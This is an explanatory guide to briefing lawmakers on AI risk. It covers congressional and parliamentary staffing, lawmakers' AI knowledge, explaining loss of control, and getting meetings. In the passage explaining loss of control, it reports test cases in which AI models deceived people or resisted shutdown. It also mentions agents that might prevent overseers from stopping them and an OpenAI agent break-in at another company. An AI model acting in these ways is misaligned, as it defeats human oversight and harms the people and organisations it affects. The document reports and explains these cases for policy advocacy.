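# Briefing non-technical lawmakers on AI risk: framing, answering questions and building trust

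## Who takes part in an AI risk briefing, and why lawmakers depend on it

An AI risk briefing is a short meeting, usually 30 to 45 minutes, in which someone explains the dangers of artificial intelligence to a lawmaker or their staff. The speaker may come from an AI company, a university, a government body or a campaign group, and usually hopes the lawmaker will act afterwards, for example by backing a bill or putting a question to a minister. Practitioners call this request "the ask".

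Lawmakers take these meetings because they have to vote on a technology that few of them have had time to study. Legislators in 48 US states have introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. In June, two members of Congress released a nearly 270-page draft law on the most capable systems. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that people from Congress increasingly arrive with the same problem, a boss who wants to do something on AI but has given no further direction.

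### What people mean by AI risk

AI risk briefings mostly concern general-purpose AI, which companies train on huge quantities of text and other data until it can write, answer questions and produce computer code. The most capable models at any given time are called *frontier models*. A model can also work as an *agent*, carrying out a task of many steps, such as finding and repairing a software fault, with little human instruction.

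Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, as when a criminal gets its help to break into a hospital's computers. An accident is harm that nobody intended, either because the system fails or because it does what its operators literally asked for, with results they did not want. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many who fear it are thinking of *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Extinction differs from the other terms because it is an outcome rather than a cause. Misuse could in principle lead to it, for instance through an engineered pandemic, and so could loss of control.

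The best-known public warning about extinction from AI is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Its signatories declared that reducing this risk should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible; Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI companies; and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how people who disagree about so much else could all sign it.

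Many experts did not sign the statement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Other researchers object mainly to the priority given to extinction, and argue that talking about it draws lawmakers' attention away from harms that are already happening, such as fraud and discrimination. A briefer can truthfully tell a lawmaker that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement, but it would be false to add that the field agrees with them.

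### Inside a lawmaker's office

In the UK, voters elect 650 members of Parliament (MPs) to the House of Commons. The second chamber, the House of Lords, consists mostly of peers appointed for life. Ministers and their civil servants write most of the laws, while other MPs and peers amend them, vote on them and question the ministers. An MP who is not a minister has no department to turn to for help with AI, only a small office. ControlAI, a campaign group that regularly meets MPs and peers, reports that an MP has three to five staffers and that a peer sometimes has none. Staffers filter information, prepare the lawmaker's positions and often take meetings in the lawmaker's place. They also answer constituents' letters and keep the diary.

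The US Congress has more staff and more work to do. A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staffers, some of them back in the home district, and a senator usually has more. One aide may cover AI along with several unrelated subjects. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy development in a parliamentary system. Congress, he said, has to write the laws itself, and its members and staffers are seldom close to the leading edge of science.

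Both legislatures give the detailed work to committees. A UK select committee questions ministers and outside experts and publishes its findings. A US committee can do that too, and can also rewrite a bill or block it by not acting on it. Its chair, who comes from the majority party, and its ranking member, the most senior member from the minority, therefore matter a good deal to an advocate. Committees also employ specialist staffers, but how much time they spend on AI is partly a matter of choice. One Democratic ranking member told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that "it would be a waste" to have staffers learn about AI in depth if Congress set up a special committee to do that work.

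### The expertise Congress gave up

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise members on complex technologies. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The studies ranged from quick reactions to events to long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has argued for rebuilding the office, thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

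The closest thing to a replacement is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The office set up the team in 2019, and it has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing".

Fellowships fill some of the remaining gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's foundation trains conservative staffers. Critics complain that such programs too often have links to the tech industry. Kosar generally approves of them but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Transformer suggests this is partly because voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more.

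The UK Parliament has kept more of its own sources of advice than the US Congress has. The House of Commons Library researches questions for MPs, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, neutral papers for both chambers. The government's AI Security Institute can pay above the usual civil service limits to attract AI talent, but it works for ministers, not Parliament. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and a parliamentary study of generative AI came out six months after ChatGPT launched.

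A revived OTA could offer the kind of broker Kosar describes, someone who can help legislators "understand what they're not being told". Briefings would continue, but a staffer who had just heard a persuasive presentation could call the OTA to ask what the presenter had left out.

### Who does the briefing

Without a broker, it matters a lot who the visitor is. The AI companies have the most knowledge and the most money at stake. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, though those figures cover much besides AI. Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Transformer reports that Congress lacks technical knowledge, that company briefings fill the gap, and that their messages follow the companies' interests. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on. It employs plenty of people who understand chips, but its revenue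 depends on the rules that govern chip sales. Its experts may well be right about a given rule, but a staffer with no second source can't tell whether they are.

Academics and independent researchers usually have no product to protect, though those who agree to brief lawmakers often hold strong public positions. Government agency officials also give briefings and can discuss security matters that outsiders cannot see, but they work for an administration with its own AI policy.

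Advocacy groups openly promote a cause. ControlAI is a non-profit that aims to avert the risk of extinction from superintelligence. It has published detailed accounts of its meetings with lawmakers, and much of the practical advice on briefing them about AI comes from its staff. In the UK, it first asked lawmakers to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It now wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence. It declines to support policies that it believes do not address the extinction risk, including moratoriums on data centres and the deregulation of AI.

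ControlAI contacts every lawmaker it can, explains the risk without softening it, makes a request, and follows up. In March 2026 it reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). It said its team had numbered fewer than 15 over the previous year, with one staff member each in Canada and Germany. The counts of lawmakers and offices aren't equivalent, because an office can count as briefed when only a staffer attended. The group's later US total, more than 100 since mid-2025, combines members of Congress and staff. ControlAI compiles all these figures itself, and the March report ends with an appeal to donors.

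### Congress since September 2026

For most of this period, briefers had to seek out lawmakers. That changed in September 2026, more because of a resignation than any briefing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, gave up a stake in the company, and wrote on 8 September that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Solender reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a joint safety bill, which people close to the talks attributed largely to the resignation.

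Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who had already proposed a pause in AI development, pointed to Coxon's post in a letter inviting fellow senators to a private briefing. Curi (2026) reported beforehand in *Scoop* that Sanders had set aside an hour on the afternoon of 16 September. The guests were Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company that summer. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the US (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). As one of the invited experts, he is hardly a neutral judge of how the briefing went.

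The proposals that followed had little in common. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Lieu was promoting a narrower bill, with Republican support, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that humans could use. On 24 September, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House members from both parties, urged President Donald Trump to work with China on testing AI systems and reporting incidents. The Republican leaders who controlled the calendar showed less urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the companies. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were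 all wary that talks in the Senate Commerce Committee would let the industry police itself.

In November the Democrats won both chambers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll finding that more than half of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The incoming majority began preparing bills on the liability of AI companies and on energy prices near data centres, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). In a letter of 19 November, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two contenders to lead the Senate, for an AI plan ready on day one, and suggested a Senate committee devoted to AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen responded by proposing a joint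 committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). In early December these were all still plans, since the new Congress does not meet until January.

The most direct change for anyone who gives briefings is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which three House members launched on 19 November: the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus intends to bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staffers whenever a serious AI incident occurs, and to put offices in touch with outside experts at other times, according to the Office of Representative George Whitesides, in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Seven of the 26 founding members who joined them are Republicans, which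 Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Republican votes will matter because the president can veto a bill, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and Hickenlooper put the Democrats' likely strength at no more than 56 of the 100 senators. Yet Hammond finds the shortage of technical talent in politics especially bad on the right, so the offices whose votes could decide a bill may have the least help in judging it.

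Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in 2023 when Schumer, then majority leader, organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. They consider this a consequential mistake and do not want the next leader to repeat it. Privacy does let a senator ask an elementary question with no camera running, but a public hearing leaves a transcript that a rival expert can check line by line. In a private briefing, including Sanders's, only the people who came to learn are in a position to notice when a company or a campaigner gets something wrong.

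## Finding out what the lawmaker already knows

Whether a lawmaker would notice such a mistake depends on how much they already know about AI, and the evidence is patchy. Campaigners have published impressions from their meetings, pollsters have asked officials how well informed they feel, and reporters have described how Congress uses chatbots. Very little of this tests whether a lawmaker could explain how a company trains a model or what people mean by loss of control.

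### Impressions and surveys

Leticia García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, judged that 80 to 85% of the UK parliamentarians ControlAI had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, meaning they occasionally used a chatbot for something simple, such as help with a speech. Their staffers knew slightly more, though one of them said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The estimate covers just over 70 parliamentarians who took a meeting between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

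The figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it leaves out everyone who declined to meet. Those who accepted may have been more curious about AI than their colleagues, or may have accepted because they knew less about it.

García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. They had reasonably assumed that software does what somebody wrote it to do.

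The same article quotes a US advocate who writes under the name Mass_Driver. In December 2024 the advocate met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 a member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's workings, and in April the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. These topics have little to do with one another, so an office that understands one may not understand the others. The facts also change. California passed whistleblower protections for some AI company employees in September 2025, so an advocate who repeated the 2024 point without mentioning them would now need correcting.

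In surveys, many officials say they feel poorly informed about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Self-ratings don't directly measure knowledge, and some of the officials who felt uninformed may have known enough to see what they were missing.

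### What has changed since those surveys

All of these findings are old by the standards of AI. Many of the MPs in YouGov's sample lost their seats or stood down in 2024. In March 2023, an invitation to a primer for members of Congress referred to "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is" (Axios, 2023). Many of those members and their staffers now use AI at work.

The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. They use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' letters, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment whose public summary included the words "Claude responded", because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's whole answer. Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican,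 talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives.

Not everyone in Congress uses AI. Representative Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, does not, though his press secretary does. HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work* cites a poll of congressional aides, without giving its date or sample size, in which 56% used AI regularly or sometimes and 44% did not. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* (2026), a trainer who goes from office to office in Congress says some staffers are very comfortable with the tools while others have never touched them. British MPs differ as widely, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*.

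Using AI is different from understanding it, but García Martínez's estimate combined the two. A senator who talks to a chatbot every day would no longer count as a light user, but could still believe that an engineer wrote its behaviour line by line. Lawmakers who use AI may also be unsure what to do about it. In a March 2026 poll of Ohio's state legislators, most of the 40 who responded used AI in their work, yet 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

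A briefer should therefore treat the recipes remark as dated. Since September's resignation at Anthropic, many more members of Congress will also have heard that some AI researchers fear extinction. There is much less reason to think they have learned how training works, or why anyone expects a chatbot's successors to be hard to stop.

A few lawmakers know more about AI than most of the people who brief them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Don Beyer, one of the founders of the new House caucus, was 73 and studying for a master's in machine learning when AP interviewed him in 2024. An explanation that suits the average member would waste their time.

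### Why experts misjudge the gap

People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know about it. Economists named this the *curse of knowledge* in a 1989 paper, and the best-known demonstration came a year later from Elizabeth Newton, a Stanford psychology doctoral student. According to an account reprinted in Monday Morning Memo, Newton asked some people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers, who had the tune in their heads, expected listeners to get about half of them right. The listeners heard only the taps and named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

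Tapping strips out nearly everything that identifies a song, so the size of that error is a poor guide to the size of errors in briefings. The direction of the error is what matters, and people find it hard to correct even when they try. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes the experiment behind the 1989 paper. One group of students predicted how companies would do in 1980 from information about the previous decade. A second group also learned what had happened, and could earn money by estimating the first group's predictions. They could not fully put aside what they knew, and market forces removed only about half of the bias.

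An expert who reads ten more papers the night before a meeting will know more about AI but may become a poorer judge of what the lawmaker can follow. In three experiments reported in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), people valued information that made them worse at predicting how uninformed people would perform.

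Experts can't rely on remembering what once confused them. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union. After learning what happened, they remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been.

A related idea helps to locate the problem. *Inferential distance* is the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim someone is making. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom García Martínez quotes, observed that people who fail to explain something have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back at least two. An advocate who says that AI is software, and that we might lose control of it, has skipped most of the following:

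1. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the instruction that caused a fault.
2. Companies *train* an AI model instead. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well.
3. Nobody can read those numbers as an engineer reads code, so developers only partly understand why a model behaves as it does.
4. A company can connect a model to other software and set it to work as an agent, which can then send emails or run programs as well as answer questions.
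5. An agent may find a way to complete its task that its developers did not want. In tests, some models have deceived people or resisted shutdown.
6. Companies are making agents more capable and letting them work for longer without supervision.
7. An agent that was much better than its overseers at planning and at breaking into computers might be able to prevent them from stopping it.

Few researchers would dispute the account of training and agents. Experts disagree much more about what the tests of deception prove and about the prediction at the end. A lawmaker who objects to that prediction may have understood every step before it. The parliamentarians who were surprised that nobody had programmed the deception needed to hear the explanation of training again, and the staffer with the recipes probably needed to see an agent at work. All of them might have said "I don't see how that could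 happen", and a briefer who didn't ask what they meant would have had to guess which explanation to give.

### What lawmakers want to know

Specialists in AI risk spend much of their time arguing about timelines, meaning how soon AI will reach some level of ability, and about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Members of Congress had other things on their minds when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on 16 April 2026. Executives, academics and companies that use the technology were there to answer questions. According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the members raised these concerns:

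| Member | Concern or question |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat, Virginia) | Federal workers may be giving sensitive government data to chatbots |
| William Timmons (Republican, South Carolina) | Whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a person's likeness |
| John McGuire (Republican, Virginia) | A model might block lethal military action on moral grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat, Arizona) | AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effect on the climate |
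| Eric Burlison (Republican, Missouri) | What districts can do to attract AI firms |
| Dave Min (Democrat, California) | Unrest if Congress does not prepare for the effects on people in members' districts |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat, Florida) | Congress may not put safeguards in place before it is too late |
| Eli Crane (Republican, Arizona) | Whether the AI race means "engineering our own destruction" |

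Many members also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could hack into computer systems. Crane was the only one in this account to ask outright about destruction, though several others had concerns more closely related to it than they sounded. McGuire wanted to know whether a soldier or a model would have the final say. That is a question about control, and a briefer could help answer it by explaining how models acquire their behaviour. Walkinshaw's worry about data has much less to do with loss of control, and a briefer who treated it as the same concern would be changing the subject.

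Lawmakers also want to know what they are supposed to do. Halfway through one explanation, a UK parliamentarian stopped García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with a specific, local problem such as a poor bus service. An MP who gets a complaint about buses can find out who runs the route and write to them. With superintelligence, a single lawmaker has no equivalent body to contact and no obvious way to act.

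An AI expert may lack basic knowledge that the lawmaker has, such as which committee would handle a bill, who is legally responsible when an AI agent causes damage, or what the largest employer in the district does. If the lawmaker doesn't know, a staffer may be able to find out the same day. A briefer who asks about these things learns what the lawmaker could realistically do.

### When the lawmaker is not short of facts

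There is only weak evidence that lawmakers would agree with an advocate if they had the facts, an assumption that scholars of science communication call the *deficit model*. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts tended to have more favourable attitudes to science, but the relationship was small.

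Politicians are also prone to *motivated reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in a way that protects what one already believes. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) tested for this in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. They asked the politicians to judge from simple figures which of two service providers did better, for example a public school or a private one. Politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their views on public and private provision. Giving them more evidence made this effect stronger, although the researchers had expected it to weaken.

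That is a serious warning to anyone who plans to answer doubts with more briefing material. It may apply less to AI, though, because politicians have argued about public and private services for generations but are still working out what their parties think about superintelligence. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* surveyed 129 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT, and found that 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

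Their case studies show how such agreement can break down. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then focused on secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. The bill passed with support from both parties after legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The case fits the idea that people resist facts that the other side uses in its argument. But the final bill also demanded less, which would have won votes anyway.

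Hatz and colleagues similarly found that Democratic and Republican local officials expected much the same effects from AI, yet in 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted government to regulate it. Teaching both groups more about the risks might not close that gap, because part of the disagreement is about government.

Information can still be useful. In the same surveys, support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% in a year, after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, although the researchers could not rule out other causes. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to US state legislators and found stories and expert information equally persuasive.

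Sometimes the obstacle is a belief about something other than AI. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were building a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Explaining neural networks in more detail would not have helped. García Martínez suggests replying with a question, such as whether boards always work perfectly. This question may win the point, but it invites only one answer. Asking "What would the board need to know, and who would tell them?" would reveal more about what the parliamentarian thinks, and might teach the briefer something about boards.

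A lawmaker can also understand the argument for extinction risk and reject it, as LeCun does. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members that he did not think AI would kill us, and in the same answer urged the government to fund safety research seriously. An advocate who mistakes such a view for ignorance will keep explaining an argument the lawmaker already understands.

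### Asking before explaining

Advice on finding out what a lawmaker knows comes from advocates' experience and the psychology of explanation, not from trials with lawmakers. Following it takes little effort.

The public record is the place to start. García Martínez recommends Hansard, the official record of debates in the UK Parliament, which anyone can search by keyword. For a member of Congress, the equivalents are bills, letters and hearing transcripts. These records show which committees the lawmaker sits on, which parts of AI they have already spoken about, and what they have committed to. Their earlier career is also worth checking. In García Martínez's experience, a background in computer science, an interest in problems that need many groups to cooperate, or a child who works in tech affects a meeting more than political party does.

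An unscripted exchange in a committee is a better guide to what a lawmaker knows about AI than a fluent speech. Staffers have always written speeches for lawmakers, and they now use chatbots to write some of them. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* cites an analysis suggesting that nearly 10% of motions in the Swedish Parliament's 2025–26 session were written with help from AI.

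The next step is to ask the staffer who arranges the meeting what prompted the lawmaker's interest in AI, who else has briefed them on it, and what they want to be able to do after the briefing. Asking "How much does your boss know about AI?" is less useful, because it puts the staffer in an awkward position and the staffer may not know enough about AI to judge.

In the meeting itself, two or three questions are enough:

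- "What do you and your staff use AI for, if anything?"
- "What are you hearing about it from constituents?"
- "When people warn about losing control of AI, what do you picture?"

The answers show what the lawmaker has seen AI do, which problems already matter to them, and where to start explaining how software could lead to loss of control. Someone who pictures a robot that has become conscious and turned evil needs a different starting point from someone who pictures a hacking agent that its operators can't shut off. None of the questions has a right answer, so they don't feel like an exam, as "What do you know about machine learning?" would. Parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that they valued being able to ask "silly questions", and they will ask fewer if the visitor has just tested them.

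The briefer also has to keep checking that the lawmaker is following. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting is going badly, and they will probably be too polite to say that they are lost. They will nod if asked "Does that make sense?", so it is better to ask "How would you put that to a colleague?", because their answer will show any step they missed.

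That sentence also shows which words need explaining. García Martínez lists "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" as likely to confuse. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Familiar words can cause more trouble because nobody asks what they mean. An MP who has worked on internet regulation may take "AI safety" to mean protecting children from harmful content, and "model" and "training" both have misleading everyday meanings. It helps if one of the two visitors writes such words down while the other talks.

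Suppose two advocates have 45 minutes with an MP. They plan to spend ten minutes demonstrating what chatbots can do, ten on training, ten on agents and loss of control, and the rest on their request. The MP tells them that her office uses a chatbot every day and that parents have been writing to her about fake nude images of schoolgirls. She also says she supposes that if an AI system misbehaved, the company would "find the bad bit of code and take it out".

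The briefers drop the demonstration because the lawmaker has already seen what chatbots can do. They start with the images and discuss whether responsibility should fall on the person who made them, the company that built the tool, or the website that hosts them. Then they say that loss of control is a different problem, and spend fifteen minutes on why there may be no bad bit of code to find. They don't use the word "alignment". When they ask how she would explain the problem to a colleague, she says that the companies "grow these things and then find out what they do", which is accurate enough for them to move on to agents.

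If she had said instead that the company's board would step in, the advocates could have covered training quickly and spent the time on what information reaches directors and how competition affects their judgement. If she had turned out to have a degree in computer science, they could have gone almost straight to the disputed prediction and given her the best arguments on both sides. Their account of the risk and their request would be the same in every case, but they would begin at a different point and spend more or less time on each step.

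## Arranging the meeting, choosing the request and following up

An advocate has to get a meeting and should know what to ask for before it starts. Experiments have tested how offices respond to meeting requests. Most of the other advice comes from practitioners' written accounts of their own work.

### Whom to approach

ControlAI mostly met lawmakers themselves rather than staff alone. Of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staffers alone. All were with UK parliamentarians or their staff, though they appear as "congressional briefings" in some volunteers' guides.

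An advocate in Washington should expect to meet a staffer. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, covers 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with staffers in May and June 2023. Akash, who now posts as Orpheus16, was working at the Center for AI Safety and had done little policy work before. Most of the staffers were legislative assistants, who handle a set of policy subjects, or legislative correspondents, who rank below them and mainly answer letters. A few were legislative directors, who run an office's policy work. Staffers' introductions led to only two meetings with members of Congress.

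A lawmaker can agree to a request on the spot, while a staffer usually has to ask the lawmaker first. But the staffer who covers AI will probably write any resulting question or amendment, and will still be working on the subject after the lawmaker has moved on. If an office offers a meeting with a legislative assistant instead of the member, it's usually worth accepting.

Which office to approach depends on the request. One reader of the dialogue, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, objected that Akash had never mentioned committees and warned that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet. Akash agreed that committees matter, especially for anyone promoting a bill. Many bills die in committee because nobody there treats them as a priority, so a bill needs a champion on the committee as well as a chair who doesn't object. It can be hard to predict which committee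 will get an AI bill, but Akash thought an advocate could usually narrow the list to one to three committees in each chamber. Elections can change committee chairs, so advocates should check their target lists afterwards.

In the UK, *backbenchers* (MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople) have little power over what the government puts in a bill, but they can propose changes to it and make a minister respond in public. There are hundreds of them, and they are easier to reach than ministers. Members of the relevant select committee can also question a minister at length.

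Someone with no bill to promote should start with their own representatives. An American has three offices to try, one in the House and two in the Senate, as PauseAI's *US lobby guide* points out. In the UK, MPs by convention deal only with their own constituents' problems, so a letter should include the writer's address.

### Getting a reply

Akash got most of the 2023 meetings by sending one short email to a long list of technology staffers. It named the Center for AI Safety, described its work in a bullet point or two, and mentioned a response Akash was writing to a government consultation on AI accountability. Many staffers replied, but Akash doubted the method would have worked for any other subject, because offices had suddenly realised that AI was important and hardly anyone had come to explain it.

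Plenty of people want to explain it now. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed a number of congressional offices urging them to pass AI safety legislation, according to LaCasse. Interest in Congress is much higher than in 2023, but so is the number of emails, and an unknown sender needs to give the office a reason to open this one. A request to an MP's office might read:

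> **Subject: 30 minutes on AI and hospital cyber security, from two constituents**
>
> Dear Priya, I'm a nurse in Harrogate, and my colleague Tom tests the security of AI systems. Could we have 30 minutes with Ms Jones, or with you if that's easier? We'd like to explain why AI companies can't yet fully control their own systems, and to ask her to put a written question to the technology secretary. We've attached a draft. We're free on 15 and 16 January, in person or by video. We both volunteer for a campaign group that wants stricter AI laws.

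The last sentence might cost them a few meetings. It also saves the staffer from finding out later who sent them.

If the office doesn't reply, the advocate should send a polite reminder after a few working days and then call. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, warns that larger offices especially may take persistence. Many members of Congress have a meeting request form on their websites, and an email that bypasses it may get lost.

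Introductions make all of this easier, but a new group has none. García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament at the start and found the first supporters by far the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily, one briefing at a time. After 40 or 50 parliamentarians had backed the campaign, they began introducing colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes. Because these factors overlapped, it is impossible to say how many of the later meetings came from introductions. It is still worth asking "Who else should we talk to?" at the end of a good meeting, since the question takes only a moment.

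### An experiment on who gets in

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether congressional offices give better access to political donors. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked for meetings with 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

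The researchers sorted the members into groups of three with similar ideology, voting records and districts. In each group, they picked one office at random to receive an email offering a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two offices received the same email, except that it described the attendees as "local constituents". About a dozen CREDO members in each district had agreed to attend, and all of them were donors. The email asked for 30 minutes with the member or, failing that, a senior aide. Offices that didn't answer within three working days got one reminder.

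| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office agreed to meet, but a large difference to whom it sent. The results for senior staff are unlikely to be chance. The result for members themselves is shakier, because it rests on three offices in one group and five in the other. (The article's prose gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares that granted a meeting. Its table shows that those are the shares that did not.)

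Both emails described the visitors as local, so the experiment doesn't show how much better constituents do than outsiders. It also didn't find that access changed what members did. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several offices that eventually signed on had never answered the emails. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, a later experiment by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, found no evidence that donors got better access to officials in US towns and cities. But it measured how officials handled public records requests, which take much less of a politician's time than a meeting.

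Advocates shouldn't mention their donations. Offering money in return for an official act is a crime, and even hinting at it would give a lawmaker good reason to end the conversation. Two emails from an organised group got constituents a meeting at more than four in ten offices, nearly always with someone below the most senior staff. Kalla and Broockman thought phone calls and visits would have produced more meetings, but ruled them out to keep the two groups comparable.

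### Settling the request first

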